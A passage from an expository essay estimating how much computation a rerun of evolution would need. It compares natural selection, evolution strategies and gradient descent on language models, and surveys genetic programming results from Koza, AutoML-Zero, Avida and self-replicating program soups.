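One long run needs less computation than many separate planets because it keeps the steps it has completed. Suppose there are two hard steps, each with an expected wait of 1,000 planetary lifetimes. The chance of completing both in order within one lifetime is about one in 2 million, so separate planets would need about 2 million lifetimes of computation. A single planet that stayed habitable would need about 1,000 lifetimes for each step, or 2,000 altogether. Separate planets need so many more because nearly every one that completes the first step runs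 out of time before the second. With only one hard step, there is no progress to keep, so a long run has no advantage.

The computer could run 1,000 planets at once until one of them completed the first step, then replace the others with copies of it. The total computation would still be about 2,000 lifetimes, but the search would take only about two lifetimes from start to finish. The engineers would have to recognise the step when it happened, which could be hard because a brain with unusual potential might at first behave no better than the others.

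The formula assumes that the steps occur in a fixed order, that each has a constant chance per unit of time, and that evolution never loses a step once it has occurred. The T^n rule also holds only while success is unlikely, and becomes too optimistic as success becomes likely. With ten equally hard steps, an exact calculation gives about 210 times the original time for an even chance of success, instead of the rule's 100. Dead ends could be a bigger problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a poor design for a nervous system that evolves first, fills the available niches and prevents better designs from developing. More time might not help such a planet, and the programmer would do better to start again.

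The figure of 10^-20 is only an example. If the chance were 10^-1000, the run would have to be 10^100 times as long, even with ten hard steps.

For a search that begins with nervous systems, n should include only the hard steps that the search has to repeat, but fewer steps do not always mean less computation. Suppose ten equally hard steps produced the 10^-20 chance. Each would then have an expected wait of about 120 billion years, or 200 times the period since the first nervous systems. If the search had to repeat only one of them, the total would be about 2 × 10^43 FLOP. But if that one step accounted for nearly all of the improbability, the total would be around 10^61 FLOP or more. We can't tell from the dates which case is closer to the truth, because a hard step and an almost impossible one leave the same record. Octopuses, crows and elephants make it less likely that evolving brains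 like theirs took an almost impossible step, but we have no comparable evidence about getting from such brains to human ones.

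## How good is selection as a search method, compared with gradient descent?

The computation needed to rerun evolution also depends on how much each generation achieves. The estimates so far assume a search as slow as natural selection, because they take its length from natural history. Gradient descent might need far fewer evaluations to reach the same result. Theorists have tried to work out how fast selection can make progress, and since 2017 engineers have compared the two methods on networks with millions and then billions of weights.

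### How much can one generation add to a genome?

Selection improves a genome by removing candidates, so we can measure it by what fraction it removes. The forum essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* counts one bit each time selection halves the possibilities. If a couple has 16 children and 2 survive to breed, selection has halved the number three times, which makes 3 bits. The Atari search described earlier kept 16 of its 512 networks each generation, or 5 bits. Over 300 generations that comes to 1,500 bits, enough to store about 190 letters of text.

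In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated a limit on how fast selection can raise fitness in a simple model. A genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Half of the children in each generation survive to breed. If each child is a mutated copy of one parent, the population gains at most about one good position per generation. If children mix the genomes of two parents, the gain is of the order of √G.

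The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters of two bits each, so G is 6 × 10^9 and √G is about 77,000. Suppose that a random half of the positions are good at the start. The number of good positions varies by chance between individuals, with a standard deviation of about 39,000 (half of √G), and the better half of the population has about 31,000 more than the average. Selection can make this gain once without recombination, but the survivors' descendants are then near-copies of a few ancestors, and further progress depends on new mutations. Recombination puts the survivors' genes into new combinations, which restores much of the variation, so selection can make a similar gain again. At 31,000 positions per generation, the population would correct the remaining 3 × 10^9 in about 100,000 generations, or somewhat more because the variation shrinks as good variants spread, compared with 3 billion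 generations at one position per generation.

MacKay's model favours recombination by assuming that every position has the same effect on fitness, whatever the others do. Real genes interact, and many variants have too little effect for selection to act on. Robert Worden had argued in 1995 that a species gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. He counted the genetic information expressed in some part of the body or behaviour, while MacKay counted good positions, so their limits measure slightly different things. The forum essayist found MacKay's reasoning persuasive enough to test in a simulation. The number of bits that selection could maintain didn't grow as √G, though he admitted that he didn't fully understand his program's behaviour.

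At one bit per generation, with 25 years to a generation, selection could have added at most 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The genetic difference between an ape's brain and ours would then be no larger than a small computer program. At MacKay's higher rate, the limit for the same period exceeds the capacity of the whole genome, so it is too high to be useful. Neither figure measures how hard it was to find the right genetic changes.

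### What can selection find in a reasonable time?

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) gives a mathematical account of which mechanisms can evolve in realistic populations. It applies, for example, to gene control. A human cell produces each of roughly 20,000 proteins in amounts that depend on the others, so the DNA that controls a gene in effect computes a function of the other proteins. In the model, an ideal function gives the best response in every condition. Each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants. Each variant meets a limited number of conditions, and its fitness is its average agreement with the ideal function. Selection then picks one of the better variants, or a neutral one if none is better.

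Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal in a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs n, for example as n². With 100 inputs, n² is 10,000, whereas the exponential 2^n is about 10^30. He proved that every evolvable class is also learnable from labelled examples, but that some learnable classes are not evolvable. A rule such as "respond when all of these proteins are present" can evolve if all input combinations are equally common. Later researchers proved that, under Valiant's original scoring, this kind of rule can't evolve for every possible distribution of input combinations.

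Parity functions, which respond when an odd number of certain inputs are on, can't evolve even in the easy case. Suppose the ideal function depends on 50 inputs and a variant uses 49 of them. The variant agrees with the ideal exactly half the time, so selection doesn't favor it over a variant that uses none of the right inputs. Gradient descent has a similar problem with large parities when its gradients are noisy, because partial progress barely changes the average error.

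A person who sees enough labelled examples can identify a parity function by solving equations. Selection can therefore produce a skill indirectly, by evolving a brain that learns it, even when it couldn't encode the skill directly in the genes. Valiant's theorems don't settle whether brains are evolvable, because nobody has described the rules that grow a brain precisely enough to say which class they belong to.

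Artem Kaznatcheev, in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), studied how long a population takes to reach a local peak, a genome that no single mutation can improve. If a mutation that helps in one genome helps in every other, the climb takes at most one step per gene. But he proved that on some landscapes with a single peak, the climb can take exponentially many steps. For example, if every two extra genes double the number of steps, 20 genes take about 1,000 steps and 100 genes take about 10^15. On more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process is guaranteed to reach even a local peak in polynomial time, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Larger populations and recombination wouldn't change this.

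These are worst cases, and Kaznatcheev didn't show that the landscape on which brains evolved was one of them. Natural selection also didn't have to reach a peak to produce human intelligence. A population keeps improving during an exponentially long climb, and its brains may become intelligent enough partway up. Computer scientists have proved comparable worst-case results for gradient descent, yet it still trains large networks.

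### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

Evolution strategies provide the most direct comparison with gradient descent, because both adjust a list of weights. In the version that engineers now use on language models, the computer starts with a network whose d weights form the list θ. It makes N candidates, each equal to θ + σε, where ε is a fresh list of d random numbers with an average of zero and a typical size of one. After scoring the candidates, it updates the weights:

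new θ = θ + (α ÷ N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here α sets the step size, and Z is a candidate's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A candidate that scores two standard deviations above average moves the weights strongly in the direction of its own random change, and a candidate that scores below average moves them in the opposite direction. The computer uses all the candidates to estimate which way to move the parent, and then discards them.

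The direction in which the score rises fastest is the gradient. Only a tiny part of each random change points that way, and the rest is at right angles to it. When the computer averages the changes, the useful parts reinforce one another while the useless parts partly cancel. For a landscape without curvature, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate the result:

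movement along the gradient = α

movement at right angles to it = α × √((d − 1) ÷ N)

With 10^9 weights and 10^3 candidates, the sideways part of the update is √(10^6) = 1,000 times the useful part, so the update is about 0.06 degrees from perpendicular to the gradient, where it would be useless. Making the two parts equal would take about 10^9 candidates, one for each weight, and therefore about a billion forward runs of the network. Backpropagation calculates the exact gradient with the computation of about three forward runs, because it needs one forward run and then a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation.

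However, sideways movement matters only if it lowers the score. If most directions are nearly flat, the network can drift a long way along them without harm. Suppose that the score curves downwards equally in D directions and is flat in all the others. If we add the curvature along the gradient to Dailey and colleagues' formula for the loss caused by noise, it implies that the best possible step makes 1 ÷ (1 + D/N) times as much progress as the best exact gradient step. The table assumes that N is 1,000, σ is small, and both methods use the same data for each run of the network.

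| Directions that matter (D) | Progress per step, compared with the exact gradient | Computation for the same progress, compared with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | a millionth | 300 million times |
| 10^6 | a thousandth | 300,000 times |
| 1,000 | half | 670 times |
| 10 | 99% | 340 times |

Most of the candidates in the last row are unnecessary. With 30 instead of 1,000, each step would still make 75% of the progress, and the method would need about 13 times as much computation as backpropagation. The effective dimension, meaning the number of directions that matter, therefore determines whether the method is hopeless or just needs more computation than backpropagation.

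Trained language models seem to have a low effective dimension when they are fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gathers evidence that fine-tuning often succeeds even when it can change the weights only within a small random subspace, and cites other researchers who taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by updating just 13 parameters. But these models had already had an enormous amount of training by gradient descent, so the results don't show that a network with random weights also has a low effective dimension.

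### What the experiments found

Two groups revived interest in the method in 2017. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks for simulated robots and Atari games. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and ten minutes on 1,440. The work divides well among processors because they exchange only scores and random-number seeds, rather than millions of weights. After an hour of training on 720 cores, the Atari networks scored higher than networks trained with a gradient-based method on 23 games and lower on 28. They needed 3 to 10 times as much play, but each unit of play took about a third of the computation because it involved no backpropagation. The total computation was therefore roughly one to three times that of the gradient-based method.

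Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber evolved networks of more than four million weights to play Atari games. Their genetic algorithm used mutation without recombination and kept the best 20 of each 1,000 networks as parents. The evolved networks often played as well as networks trained with gradient-based methods. However, the best of many random networks also beat the gradient-trained ones on some games, so part of the algorithm's success came from some of the games being easy.

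In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of seven language models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights each, using only 30 candidates per step. For several years before that, engineers had thought that selection could not work on models with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues write that earlier work had used 10,000 or more candidates on far smaller networks, although a later paper gives 1,440 as the largest population Salimans's team used.

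The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 200 problems for 500 steps and tested them on 2,000 others. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that sample a model's answers, score them, and use backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. With the same number of scored answers, evolution strategies did better than both on every model. On a model with 7 billion weights, evolution strategies raised the share of problems solved from 31% to 67%, while the better of the other two methods raised it to 55%. The average gain from evolution strategies was 36 percentage points, against 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues don't report the total computation relative to backpropagation, but in most cases evolution strategies needed less than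 a fifth as many scored answers to match PPO and GRPO.

Selection can compete in reinforcement learning partly because gradient descent has no exact gradient there either. It has to estimate how to raise the average score from a sample of answers that each receive a single score. Both methods therefore rely on noisy estimates, and gradient descent's advantage in the last table mostly disappears.

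Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. They used Qiu and colleagues' program for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. The two groups disagree on the Countdown results for the same models.

| Model | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues |
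|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 15% | 37% | 56% | 53% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 15% | 17% | 38% | 15% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report the best validation result of each run. Even so, the larger changes are in GRPO's scores, so the advantage that Qiu and colleagues report may be largely due to a weak baseline. Abdi and colleagues summarise the gap between the methods as 3 to 4 percentage points, but their own result for Llama shows a gap of 22 points.

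They also found that evolution strategies damaged other abilities. As Qwen trained on Countdown, its accuracy on a test of common sense fell by about 10%, and kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, which is what we would expect from sideways drift. According to Dailey and colleagues, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the total drift is within a few percent of the prediction for a random walk.

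Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that large drift must cause forgetting. They traced the gains to a small share of the weight changes, which were larger than the rest, and found other abilities mostly intact under suitable training settings. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. They also compared evolution strategies with GRPO using the same amount of computation. Because the evolution strategy doesn't need backpropagation, it could evaluate 32 candidates for every 8 answers that GRPO sampled per problem. GRPO improved more when a model had one try at each problem, but evolution strategies did better when it had 16 or 32. In the easier of the two settings, models trained with GRPO did worse than before training on both multiple-try measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO seems to narrow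 the range of answers a model gives.

### Progress without a better candidate

Dailey and colleagues, from the same laboratory as several of Qiu's team, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 candidates per step. For most of the run, every candidate scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. Ordinary selection, such as the 1960s wind-tunnel rule that keeps a change only if it does no worse, would have made no progress with such candidates.

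The candidates are worse because each takes a large random step through a curved landscape. But the steps are almost equally long, so curvature worsens their scores by about the same amount, and the small differences between the scores still show which directions are better. Smaller steps produced better candidates but slower progress, because random irregularities in the scores hid these differences. Taking a small step toward only the best of the 30 candidates also worked less well than averaging them all.

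Dailey and colleagues' formula puts the noise in a step for this model at about 15,000 times the useful movement. Yet using more than about 30 candidates didn't increase progress per step, which suggests that most of the sideways movement does the model little harm. *Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry but calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" at this scale, and searches a smaller space built from directions already known to reduce the error. The successes with 30 candidates show that the angle between a random change and the gradient isn't enough to predict failure. The drift that Abdi and colleagues measured is a better reason to search a smaller space.

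A small population can also fail because it provides too little information. If the task is so hard that every candidate scores zero, the scores don't favour any direction. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that dividing scores by their standard deviation can make this worse. With two candidates, the better one always gets Z = 1 and the other Z = −1, whether their original scores differ by a lot or a little. A search for intelligence that began with very simple brains could easily get no guidance from its scores, since early candidates would all fail a demanding test.

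### Training from random weights

Fine-tuning starts with a network that already works. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also trained a small language model from random weights, which is closer to what a rerun of evolution would have to do.

They first had to reduce the computation needed for large populations. A random change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights normally needs 17 million random numbers for each candidate. Their method, EGGROLL, draws one list of 4,096 numbers for the rows and another for the columns, and multiplies them together to make the full table of changes. The processors can then multiply by the original weights for the whole population at once and add a quickly computed correction for each candidate. This made training about a hundred times as fast for large populations of models with a billion weights. Kaya and Hashemi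 (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.1% to the sampling noise for a table of this size. Their own version scores one candidate for each random direction instead of two, and improved the results in 11 of 14 comparisons with equal running time.

The small model learned to predict the next character of a text. Sarkar and colleagues varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576, and the smallest population did much worse than the large ones on the same data. At the largest size, the model's error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent. But this run needed about 180 times as much processor time as the gradient descent run. The two networks also had different designs and used different kinds of arithmetic, so the lower error doesn't by itself show that the evolution strategy is the better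 training method. The extra computation might still be worthwhile for problems where data is scarce and computation is plentiful.

The same method did better at fine-tuning. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and running time. Together, the results suggest that evolution strategies are competitive when a useful network already exists and the score is a single number per answer. When the network is random and an exact gradient is available, they need far more computation than gradient descent. A rerun of evolution would also start without a useful network, but its score would come from survival or a test of abilities, so an exact gradient might not be available.

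### How learning helps selection

Animals learn, so natural selection didn't have to find finished brains. If an animal can learn a useful behaviour, genes that make the behaviour easier to learn will spread, and later generations may be born with part of it. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. It doesn't require parents to pass on what they have learned.

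Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of 1,000 individuals had 20 possible connections in its brain, and a gene for each made it present, absent or undecided. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations worked, and near misses earned nothing. At the start, half of the genes on average were undecided and the rest were equally likely to be right or wrong. Each individual then had 1,000 guesses, in which it set its undecided connections at random. It stopped when it found the right combination, and its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

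1 + 19n ÷ 1,000

where n is the number of guesses it had left. The next table gives the average value of this formula for individuals whose other genes are all correct.

| Undecided connections | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 0 | 20 |

Without learning, one combination would have a fitness of 20 and all the others 1, so selection could not favour any combination over another until a mutation or crossover happened to produce the right one. With learning, an individual with fewer connections to guess finds the answer sooner and is therefore fitter, so selection can favour partial solutions. Hinton and Nowlan reported that the wrong settings had nearly disappeared within about 20 generations, while a search without learning never solved the problem. Many genes stayed undecided, though, because an individual with five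 undecided connections is already almost as fit as one with none, as the table shows. Learning can therefore speed up evolution at first and slow it down later.

Learning also doesn't reduce the total computation in this example. A generation of 1,000 individuals with 1,000 guesses each can use a million guesses, about as many as it would take to try every combination. Learning saves generations, which helps if a guess takes far fewer resources than growing a new animal. In a computer search where simulating the animal's life takes nearly all the computation, the guesses account for most of that computation. Real learning should save more than random guessing does, because each attempt can improve the next.

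### Why a genome can't list a brain's connections

Anthony Zador argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019) that the human genome is far too small to specify a brain connection by connection. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity of 6 × 10^9 bits. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough, since it can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits and listing the targets of the worm's 7,500 synapses would take only about 62,000.

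The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell should connect, and leave the rest to learning and chance. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He thinks the compression may be useful, since compact rules are more likely to work in new situations. He also stresses how much behaviour is innate. Many animals can walk, hide or find food soon after birth, so much of what they know must come from these rules rather than experience.

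A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10^10 bits to store, nearly three times as much as the human genome by Zador's count. An evolution strategy that adjusts every weight must therefore search for a longer description than human evolution did, without the repeated structure that compact rules produce. Engineers could instead use selection to find such rules and gradient descent for learning within each candidate's lifetime. The search would then cover far fewer possibilities, but every candidate would have to grow and learn before the computer could score it meaningfully.

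## What have genetic programming and artificial life achieved?

Selection can also work on programs and designs instead of lists of weights. Researchers have evolved electrical circuits, learning algorithms and programs that copy themselves. Their results show what a given amount of computation has produced, and how much of each success came from the people who chose the parts and the tests.

Genetic programming has the longest list of successes. Koza calls a result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria. For example, it may match or improve on a patented invention, equal a result that a scientific journal once accepted as new, or perform competitively in a contest against people or programs they have written. His list had 36 results in 2003 and at least 76 by 2010, in fields from antennas and lenses to quantum computing and software repair.

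Some of these achievements are much greater than others. One entry is an antenna for a NASA mission, while another is a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. Thirty-one entries involve patents, but only two of those are new inventions. The other 29 reproduce what an earlier invention does, so the person who sets up the search already knows that a solution exists. But when Koza compared twelve of the evolved designs with the original patents, only two were similar enough to infringe them, so the searches were not simply copying.

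### An evolved filter

One of the older inventions on the list is a filter that George Campbell patented in 1917. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues describe evolving a circuit of the same kind. It had to let through signals below 1,000 Hz and block those above 2,000 Hz.

Each genome was a tree of instructions for building a circuit. The computer started with an "embryo", which had a signal source, two fixed resistors and some wires that the instructions could change. An instruction could turn a wire into a capacitor or an inductor of a specified size, duplicate a component, or connect part of the circuit to ground. SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, then calculated the finished circuit's output at 101 frequencies.

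The ideal output was 1 volt at low frequencies and 0 volts at high ones. A circuit's fitness was the sum of its errors, with any error outside the permitted tolerance multiplied by ten. At low frequencies, anything from 0.97 to 1 volt was acceptable, so an output of 0.98 volts added 0.02 to the total and an output of 0.96 volts added 0.4.

The population had 640,000 circuits, most of which SPICE couldn't simulate at first. According to Koza, the best circuit in the first generation had a single capacitor. By generation 32, after about 21 million evaluations, the best circuit met the specification at every frequency. It had seven inductors in a row, with capacitors leading to ground between them like the rungs of a ladder.

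The group then changed only the fitness function, to reward circuits that blocked low frequencies instead. The search produced a ladder with the capacitors and inductors swapped, as an electrical engineer would have designed it. In another run, the group evolved a circuit to steer a robot that couldn't turn sharply. The circuit sometimes steered the robot away from a nearby destination first, which is the fastest way to reach it. The robot's total time for 72 journeys was 1.541 hours, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.518.

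### What did more computation buy?

Koza argues that his group's results improved in step with five roughly tenfold increases in computing power between 1987 and 2002. He measures computation in processor cycles (a petacycle is 10^15 cycles). The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each machine ran continuously.

| Machine | Period | Petacycles per day | Human-competitive results | Petacycles per result |
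|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP computer | 1987–1994 | 0.002 | 0 | none |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | 11 |
| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | 67 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | 1,800 |

The fifth increase came from letting the last machine run for 28.8 days instead of the usual 3.4. That run produced the two new inventions, both concerning controllers for industrial equipment.

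The last machine was 1,500 times as fast as the transputers but produced only about nine times as many results per year. Koza's claim therefore depends on the quality of the results. By his own ranking, made after the fact, they progressed from toy problems to old patents, then recent patents, and finally new inventions.

The group's methods also improved over the same period. They began evolving circuits from embryos in 1996, soon after they started using the PowerPC machine, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the machine. A better test would be to run the same program on the same problems with different amounts of computation. Koza also warns that cycles on different machines aren't strictly comparable, and that simulators used most of the computing time.

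Still, the later results needed the extra speed. Matching one of the recent circuit patents required about 10^17 cycles, which took 80 hours on the last machine and would have taken 127 years on the LISP computer.

Assuming one operation per cycle, the 28.8-day run took about 10^18 FLOP, which a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s could repeat in 15 minutes. That amount of computation is 23 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for the evolution of animal brains. In 2010 Koza predicted that faster computers would produce a growing number of more complex results. Computers have since become much faster, but genetic programming has not progressed from circuits with a few dozen parts to anything like a large general-purpose program.

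### How much did people supply?

The circuits' designers gave the search no theory of filters. Koza emphasises that his group and others used only the parts and notation of the relevant field. For a lens system, the only important building instruction added a surface of a given curvature at a given distance, which is how optical engineers write their designs.

But people worked for a long time to develop these parts and notations. A transistor is already a good component for an amplifier. In one project that evolved mechanical linkages, every building instruction preserved the number of ways the device could move, so the search never wasted time on linkages that were too rigid or too loose. Engineers know what parts filters and linkages are made of, but nobody has a comparable list for a mind.

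In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as much of this help as they could. Earlier searches for machine learning systems had assembled networks from layers designed by experts. Good designs were so common among the possible combinations that sophisticated search methods often did only slightly better than random choice. Real and colleagues instead used 65 mathematical operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

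Each candidate was a program with three parts, all empty at the start. The first set up a small memory, the second made a prediction, and the third could change the memory after seeing the correct answer. The computer repeatedly copied the winner of a tournament of ten candidates, usually mutated the copy, and discarded the oldest member of the population. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one of its inputs, or replace a whole part at random.

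With these building blocks, as few as one program in 10^12 could learn even a trivial task. The search still produced small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, although nobody had supplied that method. In a second experiment, candidate programs learned to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny pictures. The best beat a simple hand-designed network, using techniques that researchers also use, such as averaging the weights over time.

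The search took a lot of computation for such small programs. A typical experiment ran for five days on 100 to 1,000 processor cores, and each core went through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second, for a total of between 9 × 10^10 and 4 × 10^12 candidates. If a core does 10^10 FLOP/s, the experiment used about 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP, close to the total for Koza's longest run.

Even this search had a good deal of human help. Real and colleagues decided that a candidate should have separate parts for predicting and learning, and they provided operations on whole vectors and matrices. To evaluate candidates with less computation, they reduced each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. They also recognised programs that behaved identically, which made the search four times as fast. The experiment shows that selection can find a learning method as well as a finished skill, but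 people had already discovered that method, and the networks had only two layers.

### Why evolved programs stop improving

Programs are harder to evolve than the formulas in the first section suggest, and more computation doesn't necessarily help. One reason is bloat, the growth of programs without any gain in ability. Suppose only ten of a program's instructions affect its output, and the rest do nothing, like a branch that adds x − x. If crossover cuts the program at a random instruction, it hits one of those ten half the time in a program of 20 instructions, but only 5% of the time in a program of 200. The longer program has more undamaged children, so useless code spreads. Scoring the longer program takes ten times as much computation, even though it behaves the same. Users can limit or penalise length, but a strict limit also rules out programs that need to be long.

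Useful code also breaks easily. A small change to one weight usually alters a neural network's output slightly, whereas one wrong instruction can make everything a program does afterwards wrong. Designs with many parts are therefore hard to find in one step. Koza notes that the best candidate in the first generation usually has only one or a few working parts, because a larger number would all have to fit together. If each random part had a one-in-20 chance of fitting, one in 160,000 candidates would have four suitable parts, and one in 1.3 billion would have seven. Selection can add parts one at a time, but only if each addition is useful by itself or does no harm.

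Modular programs reduce the number of changes a search has to find. Koza's group let programs contain reusable subprograms, and the evolved robot controller used one of them twice. If an improvement requires the same change in five places, and each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance, all five will occur together on average once in 10^15 attempts. With a shared subprogram, a single change is enough. However, a harmful change to the subprogram also does damage in all five places.

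A third obstacle is deceptive fitness, where the test rewards steps that lead away from the solution. If Koza and colleagues had scored their robots by distance from the destination after a few seconds, selection would have removed the controllers that began by turning away from it. They measured total travel time instead, but many problems have no such obvious measure.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search as a remedy in 2008. It selects candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already produced, regardless of their progress towards the goal. Simulated robots evolved this way escaped a maze with dead ends far more reliably than robots selected for getting close to the exit. But a small maze allows only a limited range of behaviour, whereas programs can differ in endless useless ways, so a search for novelty alone may never find useful programs.

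The last obstacle is premature convergence, which tournaments don't prevent. Suppose one program in a population of 1,000 is better than all the others, and each parent is chosen by a tournament of ten. If the computer copies parents without changes, the best program's descendants will make up about 63% of the population after three generations and nearly all of it after four. Koza's group slowed this by dividing the population into 64 subpopulations of 10,000 programs that exchanged only a few members each generation.

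Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, preserves diversity by comparing candidates on one test at a time instead of adding up their results. To choose a parent, the computer puts the tests in random order. It keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first test, then filters those the same way on the second test, and so on until one is left. The following example has three programs and four tests.

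| Program | Test 1 error | Test 2 error | Test 3 error | Test 4 error | Total error | Chance of winning under lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 50% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0% |

Selection by total error would favour C, which is mediocre at everything. Lexicase selection favours A and B, each of which solves half of the problem, and crossover may later combine their solutions. Lexicase selection requires no extra evaluations, because the computer has to run every test anyway. It doesn't help when every candidate fails every test equally badly.

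Researchers often compare such methods on two collections of programming problems. Thomas Helmuth and Spector published the first, with 29 problems, in 2015. Helmuth and Peter Kelly published the second, with 25 harder problems, in 2021. Most of the problems are exercises for beginners, such as counting the odd numbers in a list. Genetic programming with lexicase selection solved most of the first collection but a smaller share of the second, and for many of the problems it solved, only a few runs succeeded. The remedies made a real difference, but the programs remained short, and each run produced a program for only one exercise.

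### Evolution without a goal

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems. Because natural selection had no set tasks, researchers in the field have built worlds in which programs reproduce and compete without a fitness function. They hope for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms instead of stopping at a solution.

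The best-known early example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. He wrote a program that copied itself and let its mutated descendants compete for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the programs diversified into parasitic and symbiotic forms. A parasite could reproduce by exploiting other programs, so selection favoured it even though it had lost abilities of its own. Nobody had programmed these relationships, but they involved little besides copying. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

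Avida, a later system, also starts with a hand-written program that copies itself, but it gives extra running time to programs that perform useful calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest task was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they match. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Computing EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement.

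Populations often evolved EQU when they also earned rewards for simpler logic functions, but not when only EQU earned a reward. No particular simpler function was essential. The first programs to compute EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared.

The experiment supports Darwin's explanation of complex organs, because it shows selection building a complex function from simpler ones that were useful for other reasons. It also shows how much a search depends on intermediate rewards. The researchers knew which logic functions were simpler than EQU and could reward them. Anyone trying to evolve general intelligence would need similar intermediate rewards, or an environment that supplied them.

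### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both begin with a working replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead started with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and separated them again, without rewarding any behavior. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions.

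Self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Only three runs in 1,000 did so within 128 rounds, so replicators were rarely present from the start. When there was no random mutation, they still took over in about half of the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because the programs modified themselves and one another.

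*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, casts doubt on how effective this process is as a search. The researchers developed a test that detects a single replicator before it spreads. The test runs a program with random partners in nine chains of five copies each and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive. They then counted how many programs a computer has to test, on average, before it finds the first replicator.

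| Where new programs come from | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as common as in the bytes that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

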